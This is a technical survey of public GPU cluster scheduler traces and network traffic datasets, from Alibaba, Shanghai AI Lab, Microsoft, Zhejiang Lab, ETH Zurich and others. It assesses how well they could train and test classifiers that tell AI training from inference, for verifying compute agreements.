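Request traces record only serving, but a cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns work to its machines, also logs training. Microsoft, SenseTime, Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have published scheduler traces, some of which include job labels and hardware readings. These traces seem the natural place to find recordings of both training and serving from the same machines. Alibaba's 2026 release, by far the largest, covers 155,410 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) and labels jobs as training, online inference, offline inference or development.

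### What a scheduler log records

Users submit their work as jobs. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a job has one or more tasks with different roles, and that each task runs as one or more instances, the individual copies of a program that the scheduler places on machines. In one older training design, a parameter server task stores the weights while a worker task, which may have dozens of instances, computes gradients. These levels matter for labelling because a label usually describes the whole job, while a hardware reading comes from one instance, chip or server.

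In one sample entry from Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace*, a user requested eight GPUs on one server on 1 March 2023. The job waited 13 seconds, ran for 2,693 seconds and finished successfully, so it used 8 × 2,693 = 21,544 GPU-seconds, or about six GPU-hours. The entry also gives an anonymous user code, the number of CPU cores and a workload type. The type is "Other", as in the three other sample entries. Nothing else in the entry indicates what the chips computed, so six GPU-hours of fine-tuning would look the same as six GPU-hours of running a finished model on a batch of documents.

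### Older and smaller traces

Microsoft's Philly trace, which its researchers described in 2019, contains deep-learning training jobs from one internal cluster. It was the most popular public trace of its kind when *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) introduced Helios, a trace from SenseTime. Helios covers 3.36 million jobs over six months of 2020, on four clusters with 6,416 GPUs in total. That is 32.6 times as many jobs as Philly, which implies that Philly has about 100,000. Roughly half of the Helios jobs used no GPU. Philly contains no inference jobs to compare with its training jobs, and Li and colleagues list no job types for Helios.

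Alibaba's *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020* (2021) covers a cluster with over 6,500 GPUs that ran both training and inference jobs, according to its documentation, but no column records which job was which. Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2022) analysed two months of work on the company's Platform for Artificial Intelligence (PAI) in *MLaaS in the Wild*. About 9% of instances have a workload tag, which the researchers assigned after examining the job's inputs. The tags name a model or application, such as "bert" or "ctr" (predicting which links people will click), and a job with either kind of tag could be training or inference. Task names give some indication, because the documentation associates parameter servers and workers with training and evaluators with inference. However, most jobs have only one task, and the task name in the documentation's sample entry is "tensorflow", a programming framework.

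The hardware readings in the PAI trace are averages over each instance's whole lifetime, so a job that ran for a day has one utilisation figure. In 2022 Alibaba added a folder showing how long some distributed training jobs took to process each mini-batch of examples. These times are the closest the release has to a record of iteration cadence, and there is no equivalent for inference. *ATLAS* is a cleaned version of the trace for testing scheduling algorithms, and its "ground truth" is how long each job ran.

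The Acme traces come closer to what a classifier needs. They cover March to August 2023 on two clusters with 4,704 NVIDIA A100s, which *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes as used only to develop language models. The job types include training, development and evaluation. Evaluation runs a model on test questions, so it is physically a form of inference. Short evaluation jobs make up 93% of the total, according to Li and colleagues, and the median job lasted two minutes. The job count is 880,740 in the repository but about 1.09 million in the paper, so the public log may be incomplete.

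Acme also includes hardware readings taken every 15 seconds and power readings for several server models. These would make good labelled recordings if each job could be matched to its servers, but the documented job fields give only the number of servers, not which ones. A researcher could look for eight servers that became busy when a 64-GPU job started, but the label would then depend on the measurements being classified. This is less of a problem for a job that filled most of a cluster, because few other servers could be mistaken for the ones it used.

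Alibaba published two more specialised traces in 2025. One covers a cluster that rents out spare GPUs as "spot" capacity, which the operator can take back at short notice. *GPU Cluster Spot Resource Dataset Analysis* reports 466,867 jobs on 4,278 servers. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026), a scheduling study that uses this trace and part of Helios, lists instance count, GPUs per instance, submission time and duration as fields in both. The spot trace labels jobs only by priority. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that high priority covers both language-model training and online inference, so the label groups together the two classes that a verifier wants to tell apart.

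The other 2025 trace has the opposite problem. *Traces for GPU-Disaggregated Deep Learning Recommendation Models* documents 23,871 instances of 156 services, all of them inference, so the label is clear. But the trace contains only the resources each instance requested and its start and end times, with no readings of what the hardware did. (Alibaba also has a trace of training jobs that accompanies research on network communication, Alibaba Cloud's *alibaba lingjun dataset 2023*.)

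### Alibaba's 2026 trace

Alibaba Serverless Infrastructure (ASI) is a shared fleet where 81 of the company's departments rent computing power. Li and colleagues analysed six months of its records, covering 14 million jobs on 37,707 servers. Well over half of the GPUs come from vendors other than NVIDIA and appear in the trace under pseudonyms such as XPU-A.

| Job type | What it includes | Share of workload | High-priority share of the type | Chip utilisation over a week |
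|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online inference | Serving users, or other work that needs quick answers | 54.6% | 99.6% | Higher by day than by night |
| Offline inference | Batch work such as evaluating models and generating data | 21.6% | 1.4% | Drops sharply at weekends |
| Training | Training from scratch and fine-tuning | 19.5% | 94.1% | No daily cycle |
| Development | Interactive sessions for prototyping and debugging | 3.4% | 99.6% | Not described |

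Li and colleagues do not state whether the workload shares count jobs or GPU-hours. The difference could be large, because one training job can use thousands of times as much computing as another. Their other figures suggest GPU-hours. Together, the shares and the priority figures in the table imply that about 76% of the workload was high-priority. They also report that high-priority jobs occupied 68% of GPU capacity on average and that all jobs together occupied 93%, so high-priority jobs accounted for about 73% of the allocated GPU-hours. The two percentages are close, although this might be a coincidence if the shares count jobs.

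Online inference had a median utilisation of only 6% of the chips' computing units (their streaming multiprocessors, or SMs), while training had the highest utilisation of any job type. A simple threshold based on this difference may not work at other companies, because Alibaba's departments deliberately reserve more GPUs than they usually need to handle peaks in demand and equipment failures. A company that kept its serving chips full would have much higher readings. Even within ASI, the result depends on which services are counted. Generative models used a median of 5% of SM capacity in online serving, but Li and colleagues found a median of 26% when they looked separately at Qwen, Alibaba's main family of language models.

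The daily cycle is a better clue, but only in utilisation. Departments request many more GPUs by day than late at night for both training and online inference, so a log of requests would show a daily cycle in both. Once jobs are running, the utilisation of online services rises and falls with user activity, while training keeps its chips busy around the clock. Li and colleagues show this for the whole fleet over one representative week, so their result does not establish that the pattern would identify an individual job. Services with customers in many time zones may also have no daily cycle, as in the FineServe marketplace data.

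Training and inference jobs also differ in the types of model they run. Generative models account for 71% of training and 98% of offline inference, but 27% of online inference, which consists mainly of recommendation models. A classifier fitted to these labels might learn to recognise recommendation models and appear to have learned to recognise inference. A researcher could reduce this risk by comparing only jobs that run generative models, but that would remove most of the online inference.

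Most importantly for an agreement on large training runs, the trace excludes the pre-training of the largest foundation models. Li and colleagues say these runs typically use dedicated clusters with the most advanced hardware. The training label therefore covers smaller runs and fine-tuning, and nobody could use ASI to measure how often a classifier misses a frontier pre-training run. The largest generative job in ASI used over 2,000 high-end GPUs at once and consumed more than 800,000 GPU-hours, or about 17 days on 2,000 GPUs, but Li and colleagues do not say whether it was a training job.

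The trace could still help with false alarms. An agreement that restricted only the very largest runs would probably permit nearly everything in ASI, including its training jobs. A classifier that flagged every training job would then wrongly flag roughly a fifth of the workload, so the fine-tuning and smaller runs would make useful difficult examples of permitted work.

### What Alibaba actually released

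ASI's monitoring took readings from each running task every 20 seconds, but the public readings are hourly. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) describes four tables. Three contain hourly records for pods (the software packages that each hold one instance), servers and network equipment. The fourth summarises each run of a pod, called an execution.

*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Meiyi Li, 2026) uses the trace to study how far data centres could cut their power use when the grid is short of electricity. The 351 GB pod table gives GPU-hours allocated and used, mean SM utilisation, CPU use, job type, priority, chip type and pod state. The execution summary gives submission, start and end times. Zhang and Liao also use its fields for model type, number of GPUs requested and the machine on which the pod ran, and they link each machine to its rack through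 the server table.

The pod table is the most useful part for building a classifier because it pairs a work-type label with a hardware reading in the same row. However, the reading is coarse because it is an hourly mean of 180 readings taken at 20-second intervals. The trace also has no power meter readings.

| Trace | Period | Size | Work-type label | Hardware readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAI | July–August 2020 | Over 6,500 GPUs | None; model or application tag for about 9% of instances | Average over each instance's lifetime |
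| Acme | March–August 2023 | 4,704 GPUs | Type field, including training, development and evaluation | Every 15 seconds, without a documented link to jobs |
| Alibaba spot | Released 2025 | 4,278 servers | Priority only | None among the fields listed |
| Alibaba recommendation | Released 2025 | 23,871 instances | All inference | None |
| ASI | Six months, released 2026 | 155,410 GPUs | Training, online inference, offline inference, development | Hourly, linked to pods |

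Meiyi Li extracted 77.8 million execution spans from the ASI trace and could match only 47.1% of them to records of scheduling delay. Coverage improves abruptly around day 108, and from day 110 onwards almost every GPU-hour has a match. A researcher who needs both kinds of record would do better to use only the last two and a half months of the trace, as Li did for the scheduling analysis.

### Where the labels come from

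ASI's job types come from information that users provide about their own applications. Alibaba's departments had no obvious reason to disguise training as inference, so the labels are probably adequate for research on scheduling. But Li and colleagues do not describe checking the labels against the code that ran, and under an international agreement the inspected party would be the one supplying labels of this kind.

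Researchers who lack such declarations have to infer the type from other records. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of how to configure language-model serving, searched a shared cluster's scheduler database for jobs that appeared to run vLLM, a common serving program. Only 903 of 500,000 jobs matched. Serving may have been that rare, or the database may have recorded too little to identify it. Reading users' job scripts would have helped show which was true, but the researchers avoided this for privacy reasons. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) used keyword rules to sort an academic cluster's jobs into training, batch inference, serving and other work, and describes the result as suitable only for "coarse grouping".

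A user's declaration is better evidence than a keyword, but it describes a whole job, and a job can mix activities. A training job may stop to evaluate the model, and a development session may include a short training run. ASI has no separate type for reinforcement learning, which combines inference with training, so the label would depend on what the user entered. ASI's offline inference type also includes generating data, some of which may be for training another model, in which case two stages of the same project would have different labels.

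The trace also contains many executions that may have done no work. Zhang and Liao examined 40.1 million labelled execution records and found that 52.7% never became "ready", meaning the software never finished preparing to compute, even though the machine had enough GPUs. Such a record may be labelled "training" although no training took place. Anyone fitting a classifier should first check the labels against the hourly utilisation readings.

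ASI's standby system creates a similar problem for labelling a chip. At quiet times, a department can put an online service to sleep without giving up its place on the machine, and low-priority jobs then use its GPUs. Standby capacity surged around midnight to as much as 10,000 GPU-hours, and other jobs used 90% of it on average. A GPU reserved for online inference might therefore spend the night on batch work. The pod table's state field should show this, but Meiyi Li found that it reads "Unknown" for almost every active GPU pod and that standby does not appear before day 109. The record of GPU-hours used is a more reliable way to tell which pod was active.

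Offline inference is probably the hardest class to separate from training. Both usually run generative models, and neither has to wait for users to send requests, so a large batch job can keep its chips steadily busy for hours. ASI's offline jobs tend to be shorter and request a median of 4 CPU cores per GPU, compared with 11 for training. But an operator trying to disguise a training run could split it into shorter jobs or change the CPU request.

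In this dataset, labeling every high-priority job as training and every low-priority job as offline inference would be right for 94.1% of the training and 98.6% of the offline inference. The rule works because departments pay more for uninterrupted training and accept interruptions to cheap batch work. A classifier with access to the priority field could therefore score well without learning how either kind of work runs, and an operator could defeat it by changing a billing option.

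### What a classifier could learn from hourly averages

The ASI fields are enough to build a coarse job-level classifier from average utilisation, hour-to-hour variation, CPU use, duration and the number of GPUs, with the priority field removed. A researcher could fit it on some of the trace's 17 clusters and test it on the others. It would probably distinguish training from Alibaba's lightly loaded online services fairly well, but less well from offline inference.

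The same fields cannot show iteration cadence. Suppose a training run repeats a one-second cycle, with utilisation at 100% for 0.7 seconds and 20% for the other 0.3. Its hourly average is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76%, the same as for an inference server with a steady 76% load. If the hour started or ended partway through a cycle, the average would change by less than 0.005 percentage points. Even with one-minute averages, the change would be at most 0.28 points, which ordinary variation in the work would hide.

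Taking a snapshot every few seconds does not solve the problem. A sensor needs more than two readings per cycle to follow a repeating signal, so readings 15 seconds apart, like Acme's, cannot follow a cycle shorter than 30 seconds. If the training cycle lasts exactly one second, every snapshot falls at the same point in the cycle and the load looks constant. If it lasts 1.1 seconds, the snapshots show a false cycle of about 41 seconds. Real training cycles vary in length, which would make even the false cycle look like noise. Slower events, such as a large job stopping on all its servers when one chip fails, are still visible in 15-second data.

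Power estimates cannot restore the detail that averaging removed. Meiyi Li calculated hourly power for the whole ASI fleet from its utilisation readings. The average was about 56 MW, including cooling and other overheads. The calculation converts utilisation to power with a different formula for training, online inference and offline inference. This is reasonable for estimating electricity demand, but a classifier tested on the resulting power values would partly be recovering the label used to choose the formula.

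The trace is better suited to showing how often different types of work share equipment covered by one meter. Li and colleagues found that some servers ran offline inference alongside online inference, and others ran it alongside training. In ASI, each group of servers attached to one network switch holds roughly 256 to 512 GPUs. A researcher could combine the execution and server tables to calculate how often a group ran only one type of work for a whole hour. If that was rare, a classifier for rack or site meters would need labels for mixtures, such as the fraction of GPUs doing training, because recordings of single jobs would not represent those mixtures well.

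## What network traffic data from AI clusters is public?

Network traffic data could reveal the repeating cycle of training that hourly utilisation averages hide, but little of this data is public. Most public records describe training, and most come from software on the servers, which the operator controls. No public dataset appears to contain traffic between a cluster's servers measured while the cluster was serving a language model to customers.

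### Inferred, measured and profiled traffic

The phrase "network trace" covers three different kinds of record. Some are job descriptions from which a researcher can infer the traffic. If a log gives the model and the servers that trained it, a rough calculation shows what those servers must have sent one another. Others are measurements. Switches and network cards count the bytes passing through them, and some switches also export flow records, which give the sender, receiver, time and volume of each transfer. The rest are profiles, made by software on the servers that logs each collective operation. For example, NVIDIA offers a tool called NCCL Inspector that logs the type, size and bandwidth of each operation for every chip taking part. (NCCL is the library that NVIDIA's chips use to exchange data.)

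A network tap could reproduce the measurements for any cable it covers, since it can record the size, timing and destination of every packet. A verifier would probably prefer a tap to the operator's own counters. For example, AMD's *RCCL Network Telemetry* describes an option to read a network card's congestion counters at millisecond intervals, but the operator has to switch it on, and the operator's server writes the output file.

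A tap could not produce a job description, and it could reproduce only part of a profile. Chips in the same server or rack often exchange data over separate links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which a tap on the network between servers does not cover. The same operation can also produce different packets. As *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) explains, chips can carry out an all-reduce in a ring, in a tree or with help from the switch, and the method determines which chips communicate, in what order, and how many bytes they send at each step. A site may have more than one network. On the test cluster in *DualPath* (2026), each server has eight network cards for communication between chips and another for a physically separate storage network, so a tap on either network would miss the other's traffic.

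Software can infer some of what a tap does not record. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a system that uses network flow data to recognise language-model training jobs, work out how each job splits its model across chips, and reconstruct the timeline of its training. The system has no access to the customer's code, so its position is close to a verifier's. However, it was built to diagnose slow training on platforms dedicated to training, so its success there does not show how often it would mistake serving for training.

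### Alibaba's Lingjun data contain no measured traffic

Alibaba released the Lingjun dataset with *Crux*, a 2024 paper on how training jobs compete for network capacity. The dataset covers two weeks in August 2023 on a production cluster of more than 800 servers. One table lists each job's model, software framework, and start and end times. Another lists the servers and chips that each part of the job used, and a third gives each server's position in the three layers of network switches. None of these tables records network traffic. Alibaba's researchers did not know the jobs' detailed settings, so they had to assume how much each job computed and communicated.

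A simple example shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose a job trained a model with 7 billion weights on 64 chips in eight servers, with a full copy of the model on each chip. At two bytes per gradient, the chips have to combine 14 GB of gradients in every iteration. A ring all-reduce takes 63 steps to add up the gradients and 63 more to distribute the totals, and each chip sends 1/64 of the data at each step:

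2 × 63/64 × 14 GB ≈ 27.6 GB

If the ring enters and leaves each server once, each server sends that amount over the network per iteration. If an iteration takes two seconds, the average rate is 13.8 GB a second. Processing ten times as many examples before each update would lengthen the iteration to about 20 seconds without adding gradient traffic, so the rate would fall to about 1.4 GB a second. Using four bytes per gradient would double either rate. The same rows in the Lingjun tables therefore fit average rates that differ twentyfold, and the timing of the bursts is just as uncertain. For this reason, *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on deriving training traffic, starts from a fully specified model and training configuration.

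Lingjun is more useful for deciding where to put a network tap. Its tables show which jobs ran on which servers at any time and which switches connected those servers, so a researcher could count how many jobs' traffic would mix at each switch. The dataset covers only training jobs, so the count would not show how often training and serving share a switch.

### Zhejiang Lab's traffic measurements

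The public dataset most similar to what a network tap would record comes from Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute. It combines language-model training logs with network traffic data from a cluster of 2,000 NVIDIA A100s connected by 200 Gb/s Ethernet. Researchers must complete a short survey to get the download link. The licence is CC-BY 4.0, and the lab asks users to report any publications based on the data.

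The public overview does not list the fields, sampling interval or length of the recording, and refers readers to a separate document for details. The interval matters most for a classifier, because one-minute totals would hide the training cycle in traffic, as they do in utilisation. The level of detail also matters, because a cluster-wide total would mix the traffic of all running jobs.

If the readings are fine-grained enough and the logs identify each job's servers, the release could help estimate how often a classifier fails to detect training. It includes no serving workloads, so it can't be used to estimate how often a classifier mistakes permitted inference for training.

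### Rebuilding traffic from profiles

Researchers at ETH Zurich and Microsoft released a better-documented collection in October 2026. For *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) recorded training runs of Llama 3.3 and Grok-1, and some inference runs, to study what network speed AI workloads need. The full dataset is over 2 TB, and the traces used in the study are free to download.

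Bonato and colleagues did not capture packets. They used a toolchain that Shen, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAHS*, had developed to rebuild the communication from profiles. (ATLAHS has no connection with the scheduling dataset ATLAS.) It works in four steps:

1. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, records when each operation runs on each chip. Annotations added to NCCL supply details that the profiler would otherwise miss, such as which group of chips took part.
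2. The software puts the operations in order and treats the gaps between exchanges as computation.
3. It breaks each collective operation into individual sends, receives and calculations, following NCCL's rules for the recorded settings.
4. It joins the chips' records into one graph, in which each link means that one event has to wait for another. Exchanges within a server become computing time, because they do not cross the network between servers.

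The result is a list of messages with their sizes and the order they must follow. To estimate what a tap would record, a researcher would still need to run this list through a simulator that sends packets over a chosen network. The choice of simulator can greatly affect the results. Shen and colleagues compared two simulators on a network with a quarter of the usual capacity between its lower and upper switches. The simulated runtimes differed by more than 120% because only one simulator accounted for congestion. On a network with full capacity, they agreed to within 1%.

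The Grok recordings cover nine cluster sizes, from 16 to 4,096 chips. The largest run produced over 2 TB of data and a graph with more than 16 billion events. Its export is apparently missing records from some chips, since Bonato and colleagues describe only the other eight recordings as including every chip. For those eight, their own method predicted the measured runtime with an average error of about 9%, and a message-level simulator did so with an average error of about 3%. These results are decent evidence that the graphs capture the order and amount of work, but weaker evidence about the traffic on a particular cable, because the graphs leave out congestion, retransmitted packets and traffic from other jobs.

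In one of the smaller runs, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 16 chips, each chip took part in 202 collective operations in a single iteration, but these had only 15 distinct combinations of type, size and other settings. The predicted iteration time was about 0.84 seconds. A long run would repeat nearly the same sequence in every iteration, and a classifier could use this regularity. However, a few recorded iterations cannot show how much the timing drifts over weeks. For the earlier ATLAHS release, Shen and colleagues recorded only two iterations of each training run, after five warm-up iterations.

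All of these are controlled benchmark runs, so the labels are reliable, but the traces lack the failures, checkpoints and changes of plan in a months-long commercial run. The Grok traces come from researchers running a model with xAI's published design on an Azure cluster, not from xAI's own training of Grok.

### What the inference profiles show

Bonato and colleagues traced Llama and DeepSeek models running on vLLM and found shorter bursts of communication and smaller messages than in training. They also calculated the number of messages between servers on the longest chain of dependent events, which was about 60 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama serving on eight chips and about 22,500 for Grok training on 4,096. Most of that gap could reflect the number of chips, so it is weak evidence about inference in general. Eight chips would also be an odd choice for a commercial service, because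 a model that small fits on one.

The profiler may also have missed some of the inference traffic. Serving software often uses CUDA Graphs, which launch a whole sequence of operations with a single command. Recent versions of Nsight Systems record such a sequence as one item by default, which can hide the exchanges inside it. The profiler can record each operation separately, but this may slow the program considerably and so distort the timing.

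DeepSeek's *profile data*, published in 2025, contains profiles of training and both phases of inference, prefill and decode, for the same family of models. The first version of DeepSeek's documentation described the decode file as not ready, but SourceForge's copy of the repository, *profile-data*, lists files for all three. The profiles show how DeepSeek overlaps computation with communication in its mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, on different chips.

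| File | Chips sharing the experts | Work recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 64 | One forward and one backward chunk, each with four expert layers, on 4,000-token sequences |
| Prefill | 32 | 4,000-token prompts, about 16,000 tokens per chip |
| Decode | 128 | 128 requests per chip, each with a 4,000-token prompt |

The inference settings match or closely follow those of DeepSeek's online service, but the recordings are simplified. DeepSeek simulated perfectly balanced routing, in which every expert receives the same number of tokens. With real prompts, some experts are busier than others, so the traffic is uneven and changes from batch to batch. The training file also omits the communication between successive groups of layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism). Since it covers only one pair of chunks, it probably also omits the gradient exchange at the end of an iteration, one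 of the main things a training detector would look for.

The settings help explain when inference messages are small. During decode, each request normally adds one token at a time, so a chip with 128 requests sends data for about 128 tokens to the experts in each layer. During prefill, a chip sends data for about 16,000 tokens, as many as in four of DeepSeek's training sequences. If each token uses the same number of bytes, the prefill exchange is about 125 times as large as the decode exchange. A classifier that treated large messages as a sign of training might therefore classify decode correctly but mistake prefill for training.

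The type of operation does not reliably distinguish training from inference either. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* lists all-reduce, reduce-scatter and all-gather among the operations that inference uses when several chips share a layer, and training uses the same operations to combine gradients and distribute updated weights.

### Other profiles, including non-AI work

The newer *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers non-NVIDIA hardware, with profiles of 348 training configurations on Huawei's Ascend chips across 23 combinations of model and sequence length. The data include a record of each communication event on each chip, linked to the iteration time and how the software divided the model. A researcher could use these records to check whether a supposed sign of training still appears when the parallel layout changes, but the collection has no serving runs.

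The ATLAHS release is also one of the few that include non-AI work. Besides language-model training on up to 256 chips, it contains weather, fluid-dynamics and molecular-dynamics programs running as up to 1,024 parallel processes. Like AI training, many of these programs repeat a cycle of computing and communicating, so they should be good tests of whether a detector has learned more than repetition. However, Shen and colleagues recorded the AI and scientific programs on different clusters with different network equipment. A classifier could learn to recognise the equipment instead of the workload, so a fair test would first simulate both sets on the same network.

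### The missing recording of a serving network

The closest thing to a public measurement of a large serving network is *Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (Chen, 2026), which describes how an operator rewired a cluster of about 1,000 chips. The cluster served coding requests with the language model GLM-5.1. It ran prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, and whole blocks of neighbouring chips ran only prefill. Transfers of their KV caches overloaded a few links out of the lowest layer of switches while other links sat idle. The congestion lasted throughout the serving period and stayed on the same links even when the switches reassigned transfers to different paths.

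Chen describes this traffic in words and gives production figures only for the effects of the new wiring, which cut network cost by 33%, raised throughput per chip by 15%, and shortened the wait for an answer to start by about 41% for the slowest 1% of requests. Chen also reports a production case in which serving loads a link heavily and persistently, so even sustained heavy traffic is not evidence of training.

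The direction of the traffic might be a better clue. Each chip in a ring all-reduce sends about as much as it receives, while KV caches travel mainly from prefill chips to decode chips. But this difference would disappear if the operator ran prefill and decode on the same chips. There is also no public traffic recording from a large service that could be used to test the idea.

Other production measurements cover different quantities or different models. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) reports delay and processor use for a 424-server ByteDance service that recommends content. Laboratory measurements of language models are much smaller in scale. For *TokenScale* (2025), researchers served an 8-billion-parameter Llama with two prefill instances and one decode instance, and raised the load from 8 to 16 requests a second for four seconds. The compute load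 on the prefill chips rose immediately, while demand for network bandwidth stayed stable. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) tests how much a new form of all-reduce speeds up serving on two US supercomputers, with some tests based on the BurstGPT request trace. It reports that messages during decode are small to medium in size.

Researchers who design serving networks often have to simulate the traffic. *ARK* (October 2026) tests a way of avoiding congestion using simulated KV-cache transfers of 125 MB to 6.7 GB between 16 chips, with 1,000 prompt lengths drawn from a probability distribution. A draft test procedure from the Internet Engineering Task Force, *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (2026), may make measurements of inference networks more comparable. However, it assumes controlled laboratory conditions, so even widespread use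 would not produce recordings of customer traffic.

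## What do operators' accounts of their training networks add?

Companies that run large training networks mostly publish descriptions of their traffic rather than their measurements of it. In these operator accounts, a company's engineers explain how they wired a cluster, what its traffic looks like, what breaks and how they fixed it, and they include a few plots and tables chosen to support the argument. The accounts are still useful because they cover clusters far larger than most researchers could rent.

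### Few flows, sent in large bursts

Alibaba's HPN network can connect about 15,000 GPUs in one block. According to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a conference abstract from the network's designers, ordinary cloud computing generates millions of small flows, typically below 10 Gb/s, while language-model training produces a small number of periodic bursts on each server, which can reach 400 Gb/s. The abstract gives these numbers as examples, without a date or measurement method. *Enhancing Large-Scale AI Training Efficiency* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2024), another Alibaba account, reports that a training server typically keeps a few hundred long-lasting connections, compared with tens of thousands for an ordinary cloud machine.

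Meta's engineers published more detailed measurements in *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024). They recorded the collective operations of a random sample of about 30,000 training jobs from the last quarter of 2023. They excluded jobs on more than 128 GPUs, which removed the language-model jobs. They argue that the sample is still relevant because a large run divides its GPUs into groups that exchange data, and even the largest group has only hundreds of members. This seems reasonable for traffic inside one group, but the sample can't show whether bursts from different groups coincide, which would matter to a verifier measuring a whole site.

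For production jobs on 128 GPUs, Gangidi and colleagues report an average of four connections per GPU during an all-reduce and 15 during an all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU. Flows switch on and off within milliseconds, and each burst can fill a network card's capacity. The researchers give absolute numbers for these results but normalise some speed comparisons, so readers can't recover the actual speeds.

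Meta also had the data needed to build a labelled dataset. One of its routing systems periodically recalculated routes, for example every 30 seconds, using byte counts for each flow and the scheduler's list of which job was on which servers. Saving those two inputs together would produce network measurements paired with job labels, although every job would be a training job.

All three accounts compare training with ordinary cloud or data-centre traffic, because the engineers wanted to explain why existing network designs worked badly for training. But a verifier needs a comparison with language-model serving. The serving cluster that Chen described had a heavy, persistent load, so a detector that looked for a few heavy flows might separate AI clusters from web servers and still confuse training with serving.

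The number of flows is also partly a software setting. Meta's engineers had trouble balancing a few large flows across many links, so they split the traffic between each pair of network cards among several connections. They used a factor of 16 for language models and 4 for recommendation models. An operator could choose another number to make its traffic look different.

Newer networks make flow counts even less informative. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) announced MRC, a communication protocol developed with Microsoft, NVIDIA and three other chip companies. IETF's draft *SRv6 for AI Backends* (2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle as operators of training clusters that use it. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* explains that MRC spreads packets across many paths. Meta (2026) has a similar design for both training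 and serving, in which the network card can at any time change the port number that identifies a path. Flow records usually count a new port number as a new flow, so one large transfer could appear as many small ones. A verifier could add up the traffic between the same two addresses, but a tap on one cable would still capture only part of each transfer.

The tap's position in the network also affects how much traffic it captures. Meta trained a large version of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs of a 24,000-GPU cluster. According to Lockwood, in *Meta's H100 clusters*, the links between the upper two layers of switches were oversubscribed by seven to one, so the equipment below could send seven times as much data as the links could carry. Meta's scheduler places jobs to keep traffic off those links. Tapping them would cover many servers with few devices, but would probably miss most of a training run's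 traffic.

### Traffic that stops everywhere at once

Lockwood's *Networking for LLM training* summarises a ByteDance account of a 10,000-GPU cluster with three layers of switches. A later ByteDance account, *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes a tool that the company has used since October 2024 to find the cause of stalled training runs. A fault in one chip stalls its group, and then every group that depends on that group. *Mycroft* reports that a stall can spread across a cluster within a few hundred milliseconds.

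The paper tests its tool by causing faults on 32 A100s and also reports results from production. The tool detected anomalies within 15 seconds in 90% of cases. Its readings come from inside NCCL, so a network tap could not reproduce them, though it could still record a sudden stop in traffic.

The way traffic stops after a chip fails might help to distinguish training from serving. In a large training run, traffic should stop almost immediately on every server in the run, whereas in a serving cluster only the copy of the model using that chip should stop. Deng and colleagues studied only training, so their results support the prediction about training but don't test the one about serving.

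### Reconstructing a training job from network flows

*LLMPrism*, built by developers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, shows how much an operator can learn from traffic alone. On their training platform, switches copy packet information to a server that turns it into flow records. A verifier's own taps could supply most of the same information.

The software first identifies which chips belong to the same job. It puts any two chips that exchange data over the network into one group, and joins groups that share a member. This can split a job into several groups, because chips inside a server communicate over links that don't pass through the switches.

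Suppose a job uses four servers with eight chips each, and each chip sends network traffic only to the chips with the same number in the other servers. The flow records would show eight separate groups of four chips. All eight groups cover the same four servers, so the software merges them into one 32-chip job. To do this, it needs a map of which chips are in which server, which the operator would probably have to provide in an inspection.

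Next, the software works out how the job divides the model. In data parallelism, copies of the model combine their gradients at the end of every step. In pipeline parallelism, chips with successive layers pass intermediate results forward and gradients back. The software distinguishes the two by flow sizes:

1. For each pair of chips, it measures the gaps between flows. Gaps within a training step are much shorter than gaps between steps, so a statistical test for sudden changes can find the boundaries.
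2. It counts the distinct flow sizes in each step. A pipeline pair repeatedly sends messages of one size, while a gradient exchange breaks into flows of several sizes. If the most common count is one, the software labels the pair as pipeline, and otherwise as data parallel.
3. It corrects mistakes using the other pairs. If chip A exchanges gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must also belong to the same data-parallel group.

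Finally, the software builds a timeline for each chip. It treats the end of a burst of gradient traffic as the end of a step, and the gaps between exchanges as computing time.

The researchers tested each stage on jobs whose details they could check:

| Stage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding jobs | One minute of traffic from 2,880 GPUs | 19 jobs, which the researchers checked manually with the users |
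| Identifying the type of parallelism | Five jobs on 1,024 GPUs each | 100% of pairs correct with one minute of data; 96% without the correction in step 3 |
| Rebuilding the timeline | One job on 1,024 GPUs, compared with logs and a profiler | Error within 0.3% |

These results are strong for a cooperative operator, and they suggest that a verifier with good network access could check details of a declared training run, such as its size and how long each step took. The 100% figure covers many pairs of chips but only five jobs, all from internal users who weren't trying to hide anything. Hiding might be easy, because a single flow between two jobs makes the first stage treat them as one.

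The researchers' "job recognition" separates training jobs from one another. The tests included no serving clusters, and the method cannot return "not training" as an answer. Its first stage treats any chips that exchange data over the network as part of a training job. On a serving cluster that sends KV caches between machines, it would group the prefill and decode chips and label them a training job. The second stage would then probably label many of the pairs as data parallel, because caches for prompts of different lengths have different sizes.

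The method could still become part of a classifier. On a healthy training run, the reconstructed steps should be nearly constant in length, and the software already flags unusually long ones as faults. On serving traffic, whatever it identified as steps should vary in length. A researcher with flow records from both training and serving could measure how much the two distributions of step length overlap.

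### Why 55 days of pre-training data stayed private

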